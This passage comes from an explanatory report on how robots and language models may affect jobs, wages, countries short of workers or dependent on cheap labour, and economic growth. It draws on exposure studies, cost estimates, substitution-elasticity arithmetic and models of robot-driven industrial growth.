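| Production | 7.6 | 0.98 | −0.80 | below |
| Installation and repair | 6.1 | 0.92 | −0.84 | above |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 4.5 | 0.69 | −1.12 | below |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 | −0.77 | below |
| Doctors, nurses and other clinicians | 7.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 | above |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 | below |

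The first six groups employ about 34 million people, roughly a fifth of the workforce. Across all occupations, exposure to robots is higher where pay is lower, less education is required and fewer women work. The builders and repairers near the top are an exception because they earn more, which would make it easier for a robot to pay for itself.

The jobs most exposed to language models are almost the opposite of those most exposed to robots. People who lost office work to language models might look for work in the trades. People who lost manual work to robots would find many office jobs shrinking, whereas earlier generations of factory workers could hope that their children would move into offices.

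Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound because the scores ignore what today's robots can do and what they cost. Airline pilots, for example, rank 14th out of 774 jobs, although humanoid robots are not about to replace them. The scores are useful for ranking jobs but don't predict how many will disappear.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots of every kind, including self-driving cars, can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. But they can do most of that work only in limited settings. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains that the researchers distinguished tasks a robot can do only in a place designed for it, such as an assembly line, from tasks it can do in an orderly warehouse or on an open road.

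Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed on this measure, but nursing and general repair are not. The two studies disagree most about repair. Sartor and colleagues rank it high because repairers mostly use their hands and eyes. Anthropic's researchers rank it low because no current robot can do much of it, even under ideal conditions. So repairers may have a lot to fear from a truly general-purpose robot, but probably less than packers and drivers do over the next few years.

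Anthropic also found that pay and employment fell more in exposed jobs than in others over the past 50 years. Many of those jobs were in factories, which also faced cheap imports and ordinary machinery, so robots may have caused only part of the decline.

### How many jobs, and how soon

Anthropic estimates that robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks quality. According to 최, automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on cost, because they can do 97% of it.

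If robot prices fall by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, Anthropic expects the share of tasks to reach 10% in 40 years, by which time prices would be down about 70%. The average humanoid became about a fifth cheaper in a single year, and at that pace a 70% fall would take five to six years.

But the hardware is only part of the cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of what a factory pays for an industrial robot goes to local firms that install, program and maintain it. If the hardware became 70% cheaper and those services didn't, the total would fall by only about 23%. A general-purpose robot could save money on both hardware and services, because it would need less installation and one machine might weld, carry the parts and check the result. The 40-year estimate is therefore a reasonable guide if robots keep improving as they have, but a poor one if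 general-purpose robots arrive as forecast.

Other forecasts are much bolder. Oxford Economics, a British forecasting firm, thinks up to 20% of American jobs, or about 32 million, are at high risk of automation over the next decade or two, according to eWeek's *Economists Warn*. That is close to the 34 million jobs in the most exposed groups above. But "high risk" describes the kind of work, and employers may keep many of these people for years after a machine could do their jobs.

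Morgan Stanley forecasts how many robots there will be, and converting that number into jobs requires assumptions about speed and hours. If the 62.7 million humanoids it expects outside American homes worked one shift a day at half human speed, they would do the work of about 31 million people. Working around the clock at the same speed, they would do the work of 94 million. Some of that work would be new, because cheaper labour makes more tasks worth doing, such as cleaning a park every day instead of every week. The bank also expects most of the robots to do repetitive, structured jobs, and there may not be enough of those to occupy 62.7 million machines day and night. The forecast therefore seems to depend on either short hours or a great deal of new work.

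The think tank RethinkX's *Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs* makes the strongest claim. It compares workers to the horses that cars replaced in about 15 years and says that this time "we humans are the horses". A cheaper substitute can take over quickly, but horses could do little except pull and carry, while people can learn new jobs, and they own the machines and buy what the machines make. The comparison would fit better if robots and language models together could do every job, including new ones, for less than a person needs to live on. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time is already exposed to one or the other, and that the rest is mostly highly personal work or work that needs physical skills robots lack.

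### Countries short of workers

Robots are least threatening to workers where the workforce is shrinking. German manufacturers cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people, and an ageing country has fewer young people looking for work. Employers in such a country can bring in robots as staff retire, without laying anyone off.

In a country with 70 million workers, about as many as Japan has, a workforce decline of 1% a year means 700,000 fewer workers annually. If each humanoid did one person's work, replacing those workers would take almost as many new robots every year as Interact Analysis expects the whole world to buy in 2035. Ordinary machines, immigration and later retirement will have to make up most of the shortfall for at least a decade.

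Robots would also have to do the right jobs, and old people need nurses and carers, which are among the jobs robots are furthest from doing. Robots could still help indirectly if people who would have worked in factories or warehouses went into care instead. That would happen only if care paid enough to attract them. Robots also appear to make physical work safer, which may allow some older workers to stay in their jobs for longer. Gihleb and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries where companies adopted robots, in both the United States and Germany.

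Even robots that fill vacancies affect workers, because they remove some of the pressure on short-staffed employers to raise pay. Workers in an ageing country could all keep their jobs and still earn less than they would have without robots, though goods and services would also be cheaper.

China has an ageing workforce and fairly low wages. At less than $6 an hour, a Chinese factory worker is still cheaper than the robot in the earlier cost example, so the government is paying to prepare for a labour shortage that wages don't yet reflect. One result is the Liuzhou training centre, where Reuters reporters found that a new trainer may need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. Staff said the centre had no clear path to profit.

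### Countries that depend on cheap labour

For poorer countries, the main danger comes from robots in other countries. A factory that pays workers $1 an hour has no reason to buy a robot that costs $12 for the same work. But its customers abroad can choose a supplier that uses robots, and cheap labour is often the poorer country's main advantage. China Money Network, summarising an Indian newspaper article, warned in July 2026 that affordable robots could erode this advantage in emerging economies.

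There is some evidence that this has already happened with ordinary robots. Marius Faber (2020) used a version of the American method to measure Mexican workers' exposure to robots in the United States, and found that employment fell in the more exposed parts of Mexico. Mexico is more vulnerable than most countries because it makes many of the same goods as American factories and sells them to the same customers.

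Clothing is the most important case, because many countries began to industrialise by sewing clothes for export. Sewing machine operators rank second among the 774 occupations that Sartor and colleagues scored, but their jobs have been safe from robots for decades because cloth is limp and robots handle it badly. Robots can now fold towels for laundries, but guiding two curved pieces of fabric through a sewing machine is much harder.

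If robots did learn to sew, the effect would depend on their cost. At $12 for a human-equivalent hour, an American clothing factory would still pay 12 times as much for labour as a factory in a poorer country that pays workers $1 an hour. At Roland Berger's figure of $2, the gap would be $1 an hour, and faster delivery or a tariff could easily outweigh it. The poorer country could buy the same robots, but it would then have to compete on electricity, interest rates and skilled technicians, where it is usually at a disadvantage.

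Cheaper goods would help poor households, and robots could do work for which a country has too few trained people. But most of these countries have young populations, and many people who don't find a factory job end up in informal work such as street selling. The German results suggest that the losses would fall mainly on people entering the workforce. In Germany, these people could go to university or take a job in services, but a country that hasn't yet industrialised has far more young people and far fewer such jobs.

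## What robots could do to economic growth

Workers' prospects depend partly on economic growth, because a growing economy has more job vacancies and more income to share. Economists' estimates of how much AI and robots could add to annual growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to enough to double output every year. The estimates differ mostly because economists disagree about how far plentiful cognitive work can make up for scarce physical work, and about whether robots could build more robots without human help.

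### Why cheap thinking makes physical work valuable

Suppose an economy makes everything from cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*, which count equally and both start at 1. Economists usually write its output as

output = (0.5 × *C*^ρ + 0.5 × *P*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*).

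If AI multiplies cognitive work by 100, output rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Even unlimited cognitive work would only double output, because the 0.5 for physical work would not change. If physical work also doubles, output reaches 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.25), or about 3.9. With σ at 1, output is the square root of *C* × *P*, so the hundredfold rise in cognitive work alone raises it tenfold.

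The next table repeats the calculation for four values of σ. The last two columns describe the economy before physical work doubles, assuming that hourly pay for each kind of work equals what an extra hour of it adds to output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output if physical work also doubles | Rise in the value of an hour of physical work | Physical work's share of income (50% at the start) |
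|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2.7 times | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.9 | 3.9 times | 99% |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 times | 82% |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 10 times | 50% |

The lower the elasticity (σ), the less AI alone raises output and the more robots add. Doubling physical work nearly doubles output when σ is 0.5 but raises it by only 41% when σ is 1. People who doubt that chatbots will transform the economy therefore have good reason to care about robots.

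Retrained office workers could also do the extra physical work. If half the workforce did cognitive work and all of them retrained as builders, drivers and nurses, the amount of physical work done would double without robots. Retraining on that scale would take many years, but office workers looking for manual jobs would be the first to compete with robots.

The gain from cheap cognitive work also happens only once. If it raised output 1.98-fold over ten years, growth would be about 7% a year for that decade and then return to its old pace. Economists call such a one-time gain a level effect. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a fast enough level effect could look like explosive growth while it lasts.

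### What economists know about the elasticity

Nobody seems to have measured σ for thinking and physical work directly, so economists rely on estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an analysis of many such studies that puts the average at 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a review with a range of 0.45 to 0.87. A hundredfold rise in cognitive work would multiply output by 1.35 if σ is 0.3 and by about 6.8 if it is 0.87.

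All these estimates are below 1, so each implies that physical work becomes scarce and valuable. Some models treat machines as perfect substitutes for workers, but *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that this requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. The evidence comes from ordinary machines rather than AI, a weakness that *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* acknowledges.

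Jones and Tonetti's best evidence is that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. But those computers couldn't run a workplace by themselves, and a machine that can may be easier to substitute for people.

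### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, divide the economy into many tasks, each performed by people or machines. They set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.3. At that value, the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and that work accounts for a third of the economy, their formula raises output by only 18%. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

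The same formula gives a rough idea of what robots would add. Labour receives about two-thirds of income. If machines did all of its work infinitely well, including physical work, while the existing buildings and equipment stayed as they were, output would rise by 60% with σ at 0.3 and would triple with σ at 0.5. Robots would account for most of the gain in both cases. Output would still be finite, because robots need tools and places to work.

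Past automation also supports the case for automating manual tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the country would have missed 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

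The 87% is less certain than it looks because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve ChatGPT's figures, their minimum estimate of the machines' yearly advantage across private business drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise be. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. The equations no longer describe anything real at that point, but the years before it are informative. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in the second simulation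 at 13% in 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

The fast run would require robots that lift and repair things to improve as quickly as chips have. Humanoids have been getting cheaper quickly, but one year of price cuts doesn't show that they can match four decades of progress in computing.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints. Neither group has much evidence yet on how quickly the bottlenecks in manual work will be overcome.

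### Models that assume the machines can do everything

Epoch AI built a growth model called GATE, in which computing power drives automation. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast by two sceptical economists, highlighted its default forecast of 23% growth in world output in 2027. With 2027 only a few weeks away, that forecast looks far too early. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that a version allowing for cautious investors and slow job changes still has the world growing 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks. Because the model's automation depends on computing power, it is probably a better guide to office work than to jobs that can't be automated without building a machine.

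*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which an economy can grow without. As computing expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing. He assumes that computers will control whatever machines manual work requires, and he counts energy as part of computing. His result therefore depends on general-purpose robots succeeding and is not evidence that they will.

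Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and grasping are harder for machines than chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computing power grows about 22% a year and manual tasks need vastly more of it than cognitive ones. In this example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, labour receives about half of all income.

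The 80-year gap depends on how fast computing is assumed to grow. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity has risen a thousandfold since 2007, or nearly 50% a year. At that pace, physical work would follow in under 50 years. The example also counts only computing, so it leaves out the time needed to build the robots.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could build and staff new factories, as Musk expects, their numbers would grow at

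growth rate = share of output reinvested × net yearly output per robot ÷ capital behind each robot.

Net output is what remains after paying for materials, energy and worn-out equipment. The capital includes the robot and its share of the factories, mines and power stations that keep it working. The United States has about $34 trillion of private plant and public infrastructure, according to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, or about $210,000 for each of its 160 million workers. Heavy industry uses more equipment than average, so both cases below assume $300,000 of capital per robot, including $25,000 for the robot itself.

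| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by one robot | one person's | four people's |
| Net output per robot per year | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Capital behind each robot | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of output reinvested | 20% | 80% |
| Growth rate | 4% a year | 64% a year |
| Time to double | 17 years | 13 months |

The slow robot is the one from the earlier cost example, which runs 4,000 hours a year at half human speed. Its output is worth about what a person on $30 an hour earns. The fast robot works at human speed around the clock in a factory that never closes. The robot's price matters a lot to a warehouse but has little effect on growth. Even if robots were free, growth in the slow case would rise only from 4% to 4.4%, because the other $275,000 of capital would still be necessary.

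Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has done this calculation for the whole American economy. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The detailed version, *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, covers 398 industries and allows for construction delays and poorer ore. If the economy reinvested everything, it would grow at 59% to 95% a year, depending on how many hours the factories ran. It would double in 14 months at the lower rate and nine at the higher. With a plausible amount of consumption, it would grow at 32% to 57% a year.

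Binder assumes that robots and AI replace every worker. He writes that the standard forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". His description of the dispute is fair, because weak-link models and input-output tables give similar results for the same question, and the economists who use them disagree about how much work will still need people.

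Needing even a few human attendants would limit how much robots could add to growth. Suppose a group of ten slow robots does 20,000 hours' worth of human work a year and needs one attendant while it runs, which takes 4,000 hours of attendants' time. Each hour of an attendant's time then yields five hours' worth of human work. Physical work could grow fivefold before the country ran out of attendants. After that, it would grow only as fast as the workforce grew or the robots became more reliable.

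Binder answers that output could grow for a long time before the few remaining human tasks limited it. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before reaching the limit. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise when machines do 95% of tasks infinitely well, because it keeps the amount of remaining work fixed. Binder is right that people would move to the work that still needed them, but some of it, such as nursing, takes years to learn.

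### The first few years

Today's economy makes too few machine tools, and too much of everything else, to grow at those speeds right away. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models the changeover, assuming that full automation arrives at once, half of output is reinvested and new capital takes half a year to arrive. Under these assumptions, energy output is estimated to take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

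Robot makers couldn't meet the demand immediately either. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current supply of precision gears would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If very capable robots set off a rush of orders at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

Ten million robots, each doing one person's work, would add 0.25% to a world workforce of 4 billion. With two-thirds of income going to labour, that would raise world output by less than 0.2%. If all ten million went to the United States, they would add about 6% to its workforce and perhaps 4% to its output. Even a very successful robot industry would therefore have little effect on world growth at first, but it could noticeably raise growth in a country that bought most of the robots.

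### From human hands to tiny machines

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought expect the physical economy to speed up in three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and factories become "autonomous replicators" that reproduce themselves. In the third, machines assemble products with atomic precision.

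The first phase resembles the calculation in which only cognitive work grows, so its gains should run out. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, and he cites a similar estimate by Davidson and a colleague. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling every week.

Doubling weekly means a growth rate of about 3,600% a year. With the output and reinvestment of the fast case above, the capital behind each robot would have to fall from $300,000 to about $5,300, less than the robot costs. Binder finds in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* that even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 115% to about 150% a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Weekly doubling would need something like the third phase, and nobody has shown that factories can work that way.

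### Minerals, energy, permits, land and customers

Mineral scarcity is the weakest of the usual objections to rapid growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder finds that doubling or tripling the equipment needed per ton of metal would slow growth by about two percentage points. Copper is the hardest case. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and in an economy ten times as large they would be digging ore that is about 0.15% copper, close to the point where extraction costs could jump a hundredfold. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. These figures assume that countries sell minerals to one another, and China's control over magnets shows how quickly a mineral can become scarce for political reasons.

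Energy is a more serious limit. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil, and that burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Running on solar and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. Solar panels on Earth could capture about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses today, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. If energy use doubled every year along with the economy, it would reach that level in about 12 years.

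Permits could cause longer delays than geology. Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, investors will build in a neighboring one, and that some country will always allow them. This argument is stronger for factories, which can go almost anywhere, than for power lines and mines. The longest construction delay he assumes is one year, which lengthens the first doubling of energy output to 5.8 years when the economy reinvests half its output. Denain and Rivière report that new factories in most Western countries take two years or more, not counting the power stations to supply them.

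Binder's calculation leaves out land because the government capital data he uses cover only equipment and structures. A robot economy would compete with homes and farms for land, which is in fixed supply. Rising land prices probably wouldn't stop growth, but they would transfer some of the gains to landowners.

One reader of Binder's series questioned whether there would be enough demand, asking who would be "buying a car every other day". Another replied that machines could keep building machines for their owners, whatever ordinary people wanted, and that an arms race has no natural limit. The first reader thought this described unusual situations rather than an ordinary economy, which seems right. But Binder estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People would therefore still want more goods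 through the first three doublings, an eightfold increase, though they might not be able to afford them if their wages fell.

None of these limits blocks the first few doublings, so the case for very fast growth depends on full automation. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

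### Who receives the income

When a robot replaces a worker, the income from that work goes to the robot's owner. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term artificial labour for machines that replace workers in production but that people own and accumulate like capital. In the two-input example with σ at 0.5, 99% of income goes to physical work when cognitive work becomes cheap. Workers receive that income as long as they do the physical work, but it goes to the robots' owners once robots take over.

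Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that full automation of production sharply raises growth and lowers labour's share in nearly every model they review. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls to zero but wages stay above zero. Pay cannot exceed the cost of having a machine do the same work, because no employer would pay a person more than that. This limit would be about $12 an hour in the earlier example and $2 at Roland Berger's hoped-for figure.

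Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much in total. Labour's share of output could still fall, from two-thirds to under 7% if output grew tenfold while total wages stayed level. But the argument works only if nothing but people and computing is scarce. Workers also need land and equipment, which other people mostly own and could rent to robot operators instead. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails but thinks the harm would be limited.

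If better software makes whole jobs automatable at once, Restrepo expects workers in jobs that machines can't yet do to earn large wage premiums, then lose them once machines can do those jobs too. Electricians' pay, for example, could rise for years because of AI and then fall suddenly because of robots.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the long-run split of income depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, owners of capital end up with all income. If 3% of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because unlimited machine work becomes nearly worthless while the remaining human work becomes very valuable. When machines improve at their historical pace, growth in the two cases is indistinguishable for 75 years. A government watching only growth would therefore have to decide who should own the machines without knowing which case applied.

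### Countries that own robots and countries that buy their output

A country can receive income from robots it doesn't make by buying the machines or holding shares in the companies that run them. A country that rents robots or AI from abroad is in a weaker position. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* treats AI in developing economies this way, as an input that firms buy from the world market every period. If the foreign supplier has competitors, rental prices will be low and local employers will keep most of the savings, but a supplier without competitors can charge almost as much as the replaced workers' wages.

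A country that imports only the goods robots make gets lower prices but needs foreign income to pay for them. If foreign machines do both office and factory work more cheaply, it can still sell minerals, farm products, holidays, and goods and services that buyers prefer people to provide. Countries with few natural resources and little to invest would struggle most to pay for imports.

Small differences in reinvestment would also add up quickly. Binder compares two equal economies that could each grow 80% a year if they reinvested everything. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. He worries that this would affect power as well as income, because governments that don't need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them.

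Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing its returns. A government that can tax the machines could adopt either policy. It can tax robots working inside its borders even when foreigners own them, but it can't tax the robots abroad that make its imports.
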